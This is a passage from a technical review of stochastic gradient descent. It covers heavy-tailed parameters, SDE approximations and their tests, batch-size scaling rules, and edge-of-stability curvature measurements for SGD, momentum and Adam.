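Heavy tails in the parameters are a separate matter from heavy tails in the gradient noise. In the one-dimensional example of Ignashin and colleagues, a step of SGD has the form

x → (1 − ηh)x + ξ,

where the curvature h and the shift ξ vary between minibatches. When x is large, ξ hardly matters and the step multiplies |x| by |1 − ηh|. Suppose P(|x| > t) = ct^(−α) for large t. After one step, this probability becomes ct^(−α) × E|1 − ηh|^α. It stays the same only if

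E|1 − ηh|^α = 1.

A positive solution exists if steps reduce log |x| on average but some of them increase it. For example, suppose ηh is ½ for three quarters of minibatches, which halves |x|, and 3 for the rest, which doubles it. |x| becomes large only when doublings outnumber halvings, and each further doubling is a third as likely. The probability that |x| exceeds 2ᵏ therefore falls roughly as 3⁻ᵏ, which is a power law with α = log 3/log 2 ≈ 1.58. Because α is below 2, the parameter has infinite variance, even though h takes only two values.

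Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved that this happens in linear regression with ordinary Gaussian data. The tails get heavier as the learning rate or curvature increases, and lighter as the batch size increases. With n inputs of variance s², the parameters have infinite variance once η exceeds

2B/(s²(n + B + 1)).

For a single input with s² = 1 and B = 1, the threshold is 2/3, a third of the learning rate at which full-batch gradient descent becomes unstable.

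They confirmed the trends in simulated regressions, with 1,600 runs for each setting. That many runs would take too much computation for neural networks, so there they treated the averaged weights in each layer as independent draws from one stable distribution. The objection about pooling therefore applies to the neural network evidence too.

*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) extended the result to non-convex losses and to optimisers such as Adam. The theorem requires updates that bring points together on average but, with some probability, push distant points further apart. Finite data can still leave the shape of the tail uncertain. One of the paper's tests couldn't rule out a lognormal distribution, whose tails eventually fall faster than any power law.

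### Brownian motion can produce the same tails

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues concluded that a Lévy-driven SDE models SGD better than a Brownian one when the parameters have a tail index below 2. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) strongly disputes this. It analyses an SDE driven by Brownian noise and shows that the parameters still develop heavy tails, with a tail index close to that of SGD on real data.

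The scalar recursion shows why this is possible. With mean curvature λ, curvature variance Γ and noise variance d + Γx², as in Ignashin and colleagues' example, the SDE model has a stationary density proportional to

(d + Γx²)^(−1 − λ/(ηΓ)).

This is a t-distribution, a bell curve with power-law tails, and its tail index is 1 + 2λ/(ηΓ). The Langevin model has Γ = 0 and a Gaussian stationary distribution here. A heavy-tailed distribution of parameters is therefore evidence against the Langevin model, but not against the general SDE.

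For one Gaussian input with s² = 1 and B = 1, λ is 1 and Γ is 2. The SDE's index can then be compared with the exact solution of E|1 − ηh|^α = 1 (the middle row is an example that Hodgkinson and Mahoney worked out):

| Learning rate | Tail index of SGD | Tail index of the SDE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.50 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.67 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The SDE produces the right kind of tail but not always the right exponent, and at η = 0.67 only SGD has infinite variance.

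Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues combined their result with the Lévy escape theorem to argue that SGD leaves sharp basins more easily. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because its α describes the noise and theirs describes the parameters. A similar conclusion is still plausible. If the probability of being beyond a distance a falls as a^(−α), the time SGD takes to get that far should grow roughly as a^α, as long as the basin stays close to quadratic out to that distance. SGD would then leave through a run of steps that each take it farther from the minimum, rather than in a single jump.

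Either way, the excursions occur only if noise persists at the minimum. If the network fits every example exactly, the additive noise ξ is zero and each step only multiplies x by 1 − ηh. When the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative, x shrinks to zero and the power law disappears.

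## Experiments that replace minibatch noise in real networks

Measuring gradient noise can't show whether its shape affects the trained network, so researchers replace the noise and train again. If the SDE model captures what matters about SGD, a network trained with Gaussian noise of the right covariance and steps small enough to approximate continuous time should perform as well as one trained with SGD.

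### Simulating the SDE with pairs of minibatches

The Euler–Maruyama method requires too much computation to simulate the SDE of a large network. Every small step needs the gradient over the whole dataset and the noise covariance, a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters. Li, Malladi and Arora used an algorithm called Stochastic Variance Amplified Gradient (SVAG), which needs neither.

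SVAG divides the learning rate by a chosen factor a. At each step it draws two independent minibatches, with losses L₁ and L₂, and follows the gradient of

½(1 + √(2a − 1)) L₁ + ½(1 − √(2a − 1)) L₂.

For a = 5 this is 2L₁ − L₂. The two weights add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged. Their squares add up to a (here 4 + 1 = 5), so the noise has a times the variance of a single minibatch's noise. One SVAG step adds noise with covariance (η/a)² × aΣ = η²Σ/a. The a steps that replace one SGD step therefore add η²Σ, the same as that SGD step. Every value of a has the same SDE, and a = 1 is SGD.

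As a grows, the steps get shorter and the accumulated noise gets closer to Gaussian. At a = 5, five SVAG steps together have only 28% of the third moment of one SGD step. Li, Malladi and Arora proved that, over a fixed time, SVAG's averages differ from the SDE's by at most C/a for some constant C. Their theorem allows the learning rate η to stay at its practical value, whereas the theorem of Li, Tai and E requires η to shrink. Li, Malladi and Arora's result doesn't show that SGD is close to the SDE, but experiments can test this by raising a from 1, where SVAG is the same as SGD. If the training curves stay the same, the SDE tracks SGD.

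Cutting the learning rate and batch size together would also preserve the SDE, but it wouldn't work as a simulation because the batch size can't go below 1 and the third moment wouldn't shrink.

In common vision settings, SVAG's accuracy curves stopped changing once a reached a small value, and they closely followed SGD's. The CIFAR-10 tests covered two families of image classifiers, with and without normalisation layers, and several learning-rate schedules. On CIFAR-100, however, networks with group normalisation, which rescales signals separately for each example, became more accurate as a increased, so the SDE did not match SGD there.

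### Gaussian noise with a matching covariance

SVAG changes the step size and the noise distribution together. In a separate experiment, Li, Malladi and Arora kept SGD's steps and changed only the distribution. They computed the full gradient at each step and added Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the minibatch noise. With batches of 125 and a learning rate of 0.8, they obtained these test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

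| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 89.4% |
| Full gradient plus matched Gaussian noise | 89.3% |
| Full gradient without noise | 75.5% |

The first two results are strong evidence that accuracy in this setting does not depend on skew or rare large kicks in the noise.

The third result is harder to interpret, because removing the noise also affects stability. Gradient descent's accuracy dropped suddenly some time after it had fitted all the training images. Li, Malladi and Arora suggest that the gradients had almost vanished by then, so weight decay steadily shrank the weights. Halving the weights of a scale-invariant network quadruples its curvature, so the curvature can eventually exceed the stability limit of 2/η. This late instability doesn't explain the whole gap, because in a similar run gradient descent's accuracy peaked at 76.5%, about 10 points below SGD's.

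### When training leaves the SDE regime

Scale-invariant networks also allow a simple test for when the SDE must fail. The test uses the balance described earlier between gradient steps, which lengthen the weight vector because they are perpendicular to it, and weight decay, which shortens it.

Let R be the average squared length of the weight vector, G the average squared length of the full gradient, and N the average total noise variance, summed over all parameters. With weight decay ω, one step of SGD shrinks the vector by a factor of 1 − ηω and adds a perpendicular step whose average squared length is η²(G + N). By Pythagoras, the squared length stays constant on average when

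ω(2 − ηω)R = η(G + N).

For the SDE, the corresponding balance is

2ωR′ = ηN′,

where the primes mark the SDE's own averages. G is missing because continuous motion perpendicular to the vector follows the surface of the sphere, while a finite step in that direction leaves it.

Now suppose that each of the three averages agrees between SGD and the SDE to within a factor of C. Then

η(G + N) ≤ 2ωR ≤ 2ωCR′ = CηN′ ≤ C²ηN,

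and so G ≤ (C² − 1)N. Setting C = √2 gives the condition stated earlier, G ≤ N. Agreement to within 10% requires the squared gradient to be at most 21% of the noise variance. The SDE therefore stops describing training when the squared gradient is no longer small beside the noise. Larger batches bring that point closer, because they reduce N but not G.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Meeting it doesn't guarantee that SGD and the SDE agree, even in these three averages.

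### Where the linear scaling rule breaks

The same balance limits the linear scaling rule. Practitioners found this rule by experiment. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that an early analysis favoured a square-root rule instead. The noise in each step has variance proportional to η²/B, so keeping it constant requires η to grow as √B. But larger batches also mean fewer steps per epoch, so the variance over a whole epoch is proportional to (η/B)². Keeping that constant gives the linear rule.

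Suppose the batch size and learning rate both increase by a factor of q. If the rule worked perfectly, G would stay the same and N would fall to N/q. The right-hand side of SGD's balance would then change from η(G + N) to η(qG + N), so the weight vector couldn't keep its length. Li, Malladi and Arora proved that the rule can't preserve the three averages to within a factor of C if

q > C²(1 + N/G).

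A single small-batch run is enough to estimate this limit. For example, if N/G were 9 at a batch size of 128 and C² were 2, the rule would have to fail for q above 20, or batches larger than 2,560.

In tests of the prediction, the rule counted as having failed when the final test error was more than 20% above the lowest error at any batch size. The predicted limits were close to the observed ones. For one residual network on CIFAR-10, the predicted failure was at a batch size of 1,024. SVAG's curves at that batch size converged to a different trajectory from SGD's, which confirmed that the SDE failed there too.

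Li, Malladi and Arora give an example in which the scaling rule holds but the SDE fails. Each training example's gradient is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, whatever the parameter's value. With a batch size of B and a learning rate of Bη, each step lowers the parameter by η times the sum of B such gradients. After T examples, the total change is −η times a Poisson variable with mean T, regardless of B, so the scaling rule is exact. The SDE replaces the Poisson variable with a Gaussian one. After four examples, it gives a 2.3% chance that the parameter has risen, which is impossible under SGD because no gradient is negative. Successful scaling is therefore only weak evidence that the SDE is accurate, though failed scaling is good evidence that it isn't.

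### Full-batch training that matches SGD

In the matched-noise experiment, Gaussian noise was enough to reproduce SGD's accuracy. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, asked whether training needs noise at all. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images at every step, and changed the training method in stages until it matched SGD:

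| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

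Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length, which limits how far a single step can move the parameters. Clipping and longer training together closed about 91% of the gap between full-batch training and SGD. This suggests that most of the gap came from too few steps and unstable training rather than from the lack of random exploration. The linear scaling rule would not have helped in choosing the learning rate, because it prescribes 39 for the full batch, while the successful runs peaked at 0.4 or 0.8.

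The penalty closed most of the remaining gap. Smith and colleagues had derived it for shuffled SGD, and it is proportional to the average squared gradient norm of the minibatch losses. Geiping and colleagues computed it over fixed blocks of images, so it added no randomness. Adding the same penalty to SGD had no significant effect, as expected if SGD already applies it implicitly.

Random image augmentation was still a source of noise in these runs. Without augmentation, the full-batch method reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its standard settings and 90.07% for tuned SGD. With ten fixed augmented copies of the dataset, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. The full-batch method matched or beat SGD on larger residual networks and came within about half a point of it on VGG-16.

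These results show that good generalisation on this task doesn't require random gradients. Geiping and colleagues conclude that a theory relying only on randomness is unlikely to explain why deep learning succeeds. But noise may still matter when training with SGD, since two methods can reach the same accuracy for different reasons, and full-batch training needed several changes to match SGD's accuracy.

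The successful method still uses the noise covariance, because its penalty includes the disagreement between minibatch gradients. The penalty replaces random noise with a steady push towards parameters where these gradients agree. This fits accounts in which noise matters through the average drift it causes, such as the drift of label noise SGD towards lower curvature. It fits less well with accounts that need chance escapes over barriers.

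Two further comparisons support this reading. SGD that used the same minibatches in the same order every epoch still reached 95.25%, so new randomness in each epoch contributed little. Simple artificial noise was a poor substitute for minibatch noise in full-batch training with the original settings. Additive noise lowered accuracy to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%. Matched Gaussian noise did far better in Li, Malladi and Arora's experiment, but the set-ups are too different to compare directly.

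### SDEs for adaptive optimizers

Adaptive optimizers need different equations because they use the noisy gradients to set the size of each step. RMSprop keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the step by √v. Adam does the same and also averages the gradient itself.

Malladi and colleagues derived SDEs for RMSprop and Adam. A simple case shows the central idea. The average gradient g is constant, and the noise in each parameter's gradient has a much larger standard deviation s. The optimizer divides the gradient by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients. Then √v is close to s, and each step is about −(η/s) times the noisy gradient. After k steps, the parameter has moved by −kηg/s on average, with variance kη². If the batch grows by a factor of q, s falls by a factor of √q. The square-root scaling rule keeps the mean and variance unchanged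 by multiplying the learning rate by √q and dividing the number of steps by q. The full rule also multiplies 1 − β by q, where β is the weight a running average gives to its previous value.

The derivation works only if noise dominates the gradient. If the gradient dominates, √v is close to |g| and every step has length about η, however strong the noise is. Malladi and colleagues showed that no SDE approximation exists in that case. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) cites Malladi and colleagues' measurements across several tasks, in which the squared gradient was at most a few hundred times the noise variance of one parameter. Summed over a million parameters, the noise variance would be thousands of times larger than the squared gradient.

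On CIFAR-10, the square-root rule kept accuracy within 3 percentage points as batches grew from 256 to 8,192. Malladi and colleagues also adapted SVAG to Adam. Their version multiplies the noise's standard deviation by *a* and takes *a*² steps for each original step. On ResNet-50, simulations with *a* up to 8 stayed close to Adam in training and test accuracy, gradient size and total noise variance. Gradient size and noise variance are smooth quantities of the kind the approximation theorems cover, so this test was more demanding than comparing accuracy alone.

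Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, argue that these equations are accurate mainly near minima. In their own SDE for AdamW, which is Adam with a separate weight-decay step, v tracks the noise variance plus the squared gradient. They solved their equations directly, with full gradients, for four small networks, including a transformer on handwritten digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The resulting loss curves were close to those of the optimizers, and for Adam and RMSprop they were closer than the curves from the earlier SDEs. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two approaches. It finds that the limiting equation depends on how the other settings change as the learning rate shrinks. One choice keeps the squared gradient in the equation, and another matches the square-root rule.

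The two groups also disagree about scaling. The 2024 study multiplies 1 − β by √q instead of q, because its rule is meant to preserve a bound on the final loss rather than the whole process. Tests on a 160-million-parameter language model gave this version some support. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that the best learning rate for a 30-million-parameter model didn't follow the square-root rule. Keeping the memory of the squared-gradient average constant when measured in data did work, and this is close to multiplying 1 − β by q.

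Other tests favour the square-root rule. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, extended it to weight decay and trained language models at several batch sizes. Learning rates carried over between batch sizes only when they used the rule. They expect this to hold only while the steps remain small enough for the SDE to apply. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports that SDE-based scaling keeps the loss constant only below a critical batch size. There may be no single correct rule. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) shows that, in a simplified quadratic model, the best rule can differ between directions with different ratios of curvature to noise.

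The 2026 privacy study instead tested SDE predictions of how excess loss depends on the privacy budget. Private training limits each example's influence on the gradient and adds Gaussian noise, with more noise for a smaller budget. With the other settings fixed, the SDEs predict that halving the budget quadruples the excess loss of private SGD but only doubles that of an optimizer that uses just the signs of the gradient. Classifiers trained on film reviews and programming questions showed this pattern, and private Adam behaved like the sign-based method. But these classifiers were logistic regressions, whose loss has no separate valleys, so the tests can't show whether SDEs predict which solution training selects.

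On the 2024 study's simple landscape with several basins, the β settings influenced which basin AdamW entered, but not the loss it eventually reached there. A scaling rule that preserves the final loss could therefore still change which solution training selects.

### Equal accuracy does not mean the same solution

Li, Malladi and Arora acknowledge that their SVAG experiments confirm only that the accuracy curves are close. In the matched-noise experiment, SGD misclassified 10.6% of the test images and the Gaussian version 10.7%. The two networks could have made nearly the same mistakes or disagreed on as many as 21.3% of the images. On inputs unlike the test images, they could differ even more.

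Comparing predictions image by image would be more informative, but two SGD runs with different random minibatches also disagree on some images. The comparison would therefore need to check whether an SGD run and an SDE run disagree more than two SGD runs do. Other experiments that replace minibatch noise compare the curvature of the loss at the solutions, which comes closer to testing which solution training selects but still doesn't identify the learned function.

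*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) went further by tracking the sparsity of the learned features and the rank of the Jacobian (the matrix of how each output changes with each parameter), as well as training and test loss. A simulated SDE, with steps a tenth the size of SGD's, reproduced the general course of all four. But the simulation took its noise strength from the training loss of the SGD run it was meant to match, multiplied by a constant chosen separately for each setting. The agreement therefore shows that such an SDE can imitate SGD's path to sparse features, but not that it could have predicted that path.

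## Curvature measurements at the edge of stability

Measuring the curvature where training ends is a stricter test of an SDE than comparing accuracy. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds a limit set by the learning rate, but the SDE's drift has no such limit.

### The limit 2/η

Take a loss with one parameter, L = ½aθ². Its slope is aθ, so a step of gradient descent takes θ to

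θ − ηaθ = (1 − ηa)θ.

The distance from the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With many parameters, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate instability in gradient descent with a quadratic bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At step size η = 0.09, each step multiplies the displacements from the minimum in these two directions by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. At η = 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, so the displacement in the steep direction grows.

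Over a time η, the SDE's drift instead multiplies the displacement by e^(−ηa), which is below 1 for every positive a. This is why, in the earlier example with η = 2.1, the SDE settled around a minimum that SGD left.

This difference can select a solution without any noise. On the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, the sharpness is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at (2, ½). Gradient flow can settle at either point, but gradient descent with η = 0.3 can settle only at (1, 1), because the limit at that step size is 6.7.

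### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

Cohen and colleagues found that neural networks reach this limit without tuning. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent. With squared error loss and a very small learning rate, the sharpness rose during almost all of training, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. In a VGG image classifier trained by gradient flow, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 to be stable at that peak.

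At η = 0.01, the small network's sharpness rose to 2/η = 200. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as they would on a quadratic, and after about 215 steps the training loss spiked. The loss then resumed falling, with frequent brief rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. A quadratic model can't explain why the oscillations stop growing, so theories of the edge of stability use higher derivatives of the loss.

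Cohen and colleagues tested whether the learning rate was limiting the sharpness by cutting the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during training. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit of 300. The learning rate therefore limits the sharpness, and a network trained with a larger learning rate ends in a flatter region even when every gradient is exact. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below the limit and 1,000 steps at a larger one.

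The pattern has exceptions. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training. Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness affects generalisation.

The plateau is also only approximately at 2/η. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with many full-batch methods. Under plain gradient descent, the median sharpness at the edge ranged from 0.90 to 1.62 times 2/η, rising with the learning rate. With AdaGrad, an adaptive optimizer, it reached 21 times the corresponding limit. They attribute the excess to the direction of the steps, because the curvature along a step is lower than the sharpness when the step lies only partly along the sharpest direction.

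*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, shows where a continuous-time model remains accurate. They trained networks with ten optimizers over a wide range of learning rates, using batches of 4,096. At low learning rates, measured on a common scale, all the optimizers followed nearly the same path, close to gradient flow. The loss hardly fell in these runs, and the sharpness ended below its initial value. Progressive sharpening appeared at intermediate learning rates, where the paths still largely coincided. At high learning rates, the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate and depended on the optimizer.

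### Oscillation from noise and from curvature

Cohen and colleagues found that, with minibatches, the sharpness did not level off at any fixed value, though it depended strongly on learning rate and batch size. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) looked for a different measure of curvature that does level off. They first had to distinguish two reasons why SGD oscillates.

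Gradient noise alone can make SGD oscillate. Suppose a model outputs a single number θ and has two training examples, with correct answers 1 and −1. With half the squared error as the loss and one example per step, SGD takes θ to (1 − η)θ ± η. θ never settles, and its long-run variance is η/(2 − η). Raising η from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the variance from 0.05 to 0.33, and θ then keeps fluctuating with the new variance. The curvature is 1 throughout, far below 2/η.

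Curvature causes oscillation when steps overshoot. If SGD is near its stability limit, a small increase in the learning rate η makes the parameters leave their current region and then settle in a flatter one. The loss spikes and then recovers, which Andreyev and Beneventano call a catapult.

A measurement equal to 2/η doesn't prove that curvature is the cause. Let g_B be the gradient of minibatch B and H the full-batch Hessian. Andreyev and Beneventano show that

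E[g_Bᵀ H g_B] / ‖∇L‖²

is close to 2/η whenever SGD oscillates steadily. In the two-example model, the ratio of the long-run averages is exactly 2/η, although the oscillation there comes entirely from noise.

### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano's measure replaces the full-batch Hessian with the Hessian H_B of the same minibatch:

batch sharpness = E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E‖g_B‖².

It is the average curvature of each minibatch loss along its own gradient, weighted by the squared size of that gradient. The value 2/η follows from the effect of one step. If the minibatch losses are quadratic, the step changes the loss on its own minibatch by

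−η‖g_B‖² + ½η² g_Bᵀ H_B g_B.

On average, an SGD step lowers the loss on its own mini-batch exactly when batch sharpness is below 2/η. In the two-example model, batch sharpness is always 1, so it correctly gives no sign of instability.

Batch sharpness can be much larger than full-batch sharpness. Suppose each minibatch has the loss ½hθ², where h is 1 for nine minibatches in ten and 10 for the rest. The full-batch curvature is 1.9. The minibatches with h = 10 have gradients ten times as large, so each receives 100 times the weight in batch sharpness. Batch sharpness is therefore 100.9/10.9 ≈ 9.3.

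Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small residual network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, with squared error and plain SGD. In each case, batch sharpness rose and then hovered around 2/η, whatever the batch size. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower value, which decreased with batch size. This accounts for the familiar finding that small batches and large learning rates lead to flatter solutions.

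The size of the gap is harder to predict. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, measured it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200:

| Network | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 208 | 191 |
| Convolutional | 202 | 131 |

For the fully connected network, the gap shrank roughly as B^(−1.27), somewhat faster than the predicted 1/B. Andreyev and Beneventano found no power law that held across their settings. They argue that the final sharpness depends on the path taken during sharpening, so no formula that treats the parameters as fixed can predict it.

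The evidence that 2/η is the stability limit for batch sharpness comes mainly from experiments. Andreyev and Beneventano also state a theorem that the average squared minibatch gradient grows exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin proportional to η. The one-parameter example with h equal to 1 or 10 is an exception. At η = 0.25 the limit is 8 and batch sharpness is 9.3, but the average squared distance from the minimum shrinks by 27% per step, and the squared gradients shrink with it. The theorem's margin does not explain the exception, because multiplying both values of h by a large number and dividing η by the same number makes the margin negligible without changing the rate of shrinkage. This example is stable exactly when E[h²]/E[h] < 2/η, and E[h²]/E[h] is only 5.7. Batch sharpness can therefore indicate instability, but instability does not always begin exactly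 when it passes 2/η.

### Changing η and B during training

To test whether batch sharpness controls stability, Andreyev and Beneventano changed the learning rate or batch size partway through training. They used 32,000 images because sharpening resumes only if the dataset is complex enough.

| Change | Immediate effect | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Higher η | batch sharpness is above the new limit; catapult | settles near the new, lower limit |
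| Lower η | batch sharpness dips | rises towards the new, higher limit |
| Smaller B | batch sharpness jumps above the limit; catapult | returns to the same limit |
| Larger B | batch sharpness drops | rises again towards the same limit |

Reducing the batch size caused a catapult, even though it did not change the full-batch loss or its sharpness, which was already below 2/η. Full-batch sharpness therefore did not determine stability.

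The timing of the change matters too. Andreyev and Beneventano doubled η, which halved the limit on batch sharpness. The loss spiked when batch sharpness was already above the new limit. It did not spike when they doubled η earlier, even though the ratio that only signals oscillation was already at 2/η.

In the same experiments, full-batch sharpness rose after a cut in the learning rate but settled lower than it would have if the whole run had used the smaller rate. The final values of η and B therefore don't determine the curvature of the solution. A theory based on a stationary distribution would miss this effect of earlier settings, because the stationary distribution depends only on the current settings.

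### Which substitute noise lowers the sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano then tested whether artificial noise could produce the lower plateau. They compared SGD at batch size 16 to three versions of full-batch gradient descent, each with a different kind of noise. The first put random Gaussian weights on the training examples at every step. The second added Gaussian noise that matched the variance of SGD's noise in each parameter but was uncorrelated between parameters. The third added Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction.

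Only randomly weighting the examples made the sharpness settle well below 2/η, as it does under SGD. Andreyev and Beneventano attribute this to the Hessian of the loss used at each step. A minibatch, or a random weighting of the examples, defines a new loss with its own curvature, whereas noise added directly to the gradient leaves the curvature at its full-batch value. In their analysis of quadratic losses, the stability limit also equals the full-batch limit if every example has the same Hessian.

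They conclude that standard SDEs can't describe where SGD ends up, because these equations typically ignore everything about the minibatch Hessians except their mean. This is true of the Langevin model and of any SDE with constant noise. The general SDE model keeps more information, since curvature that varies between minibatches makes Σ grow with distance from the minimum. In the example with h equal to 1 or 10, the minibatch gradient is hθ, so the noise variance is 7.29θ². The average squared distance from the minimum then stays bounded up to these learning rates:

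| Process | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent, with or without constant Gaussian noise | 1.05 |
| SGD | 0.35 |
| Gradient descent plus Gaussian noise of variance 7.29θ² | 0.35 |
| SDE with noise variance 7.29θ² | 0.52 |
| Langevin model | no limit |

Gaussian noise that depends on position in the right way thus gives exactly SGD's limit, as long as the steps stay finite. The SDE's limit is too high, as it was in Ignashin and colleagues' example.

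By the same reasoning, the substitution experiment supports Gaussian noise with SGD's covariance, although Andreyev and Beneventano write that injected noise fails even when its covariance equals SGD's. A sum of gradients with Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian. If the weights have the same covariance as those of random minibatches, the result is Gaussian noise with SGD's covariance at every point. The version that worked used such noise, consistent with the earlier finding that matched Gaussian noise reproduces SGD's test accuracy. The two versions that failed had the wrong covariance. Dropping the correlations between parameters changes the direction of the noise, so it no longer acts mainly in directions where the minibatch losses are steep.

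The SDE still can't represent batch sharpness itself. In the one-parameter example, batch sharpness is E[h³]/E[h²], but the SDE's drift and noise depend only on E[h] and E[h²]. Two training problems with the same SDE can therefore have different batch sharpness.

### Momentum

Andreyev and Beneventano studied only image classifiers trained with plain SGD, mostly on small subsets of the data. Most practical training uses momentum, which adds β times the previous step to each new one. For full-batch gradient descent, momentum raises the limit on sharpness from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η, and Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness levels off there.

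With small batches, momentum has the opposite effect. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that batch sharpness settled near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. At the common setting β = 0.9, the second value is 19 times the first. "Small" meant at most 16 images for a dataset of 8,000, and much ordinary training on CIFAR-10 falls between the two cases. (Their measure averages the curvature along each minibatch gradient without weighting by gradient size, so its values can differ from those of the earlier measure.)

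For one parameter with mean curvature λ and curvature variance s² between minibatches, they derived the largest stable learning rate exactly:

1/η_max = λ/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2λ(1 − β)).

The first term comes from the mean curvature and the second from its variation. In the example with h equal to 1 or 10, momentum of 0.9 raises the full-batch limit from 1.05 to 2 but lowers SGD's limit from 0.35 to 0.05. Momentum accumulates about ten steps' worth of gradient, which also amplifies the random changes in curvature.

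As with plain SGD, raising η or reducing B during training caused catapults. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 also caused them when batches were small. The experiments cover two image datasets and networks no larger than ResNet-18.

Training runs can reach similar curvature but different solutions. In one comparison with small batches, SGD with momentum and plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − β) reached about the same full-batch sharpness, but their paths did not stay close, and the networks remained different in both their parameters and the functions they computed.

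### Adam and language models

Because Adam rescales each parameter's step, the relevant curvature is that of the loss after the same rescaling. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the limit on this preconditioned sharpness as

(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. At β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η. The ordinary sharpness can continue to rise even while the preconditioned sharpness stays at its limit, so the edge no longer guarantees a flat solution in the original coordinates.

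Finding Hessian eigenvalues takes a great deal of computation for large language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, instead search along the optimizer's next step for the smallest learning rate η_c at which the loss would increase. They define critical sharpness as 2/η_c and can usually find it with five or six evaluations of the loss. In GPT-style models trained with AdamW, critical sharpness and preconditioned sharpness both fell as the learning rate warmed up and rose as it decayed. While the learning rate was constant, preconditioned sharpness stayed at its limit and critical sharpness oscillated below it. Critical sharpness also rose over the training of OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. This confirms progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but a rise alone doesn't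 show that the models had reached a stability limit.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the limit more directly in language models with up to 787 million parameters. They took a quadratic approximation of the loss at a point in training and ran the optimizer on it at different learning rates. The approximation always had directions of negative curvature, and the optimizer diverged along them at every learning rate, although real training remained stable. Escape formulas that assume a bowl-shaped minimum therefore don't describe these models without modification.

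After correcting for the negative curvature, they found in one example that the approximation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Most training runs were similarly close to the limit of stability. This edge disappeared when the learning rate was small enough, such as after decay, and when the batch size fell below a threshold. The threshold was proportional to the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. Finite steps should matter less below the threshold, which fits the finding that SDE-based scaling rules for language models work only at smaller batch sizes.

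## Equations that keep the finite step

The SDE model has no stability limit at 2/η because its drift never overshoots. Several groups have therefore looked for differential equations that account for overshooting. They first had to explain why gradient descent doesn't diverge when it crosses the limit.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

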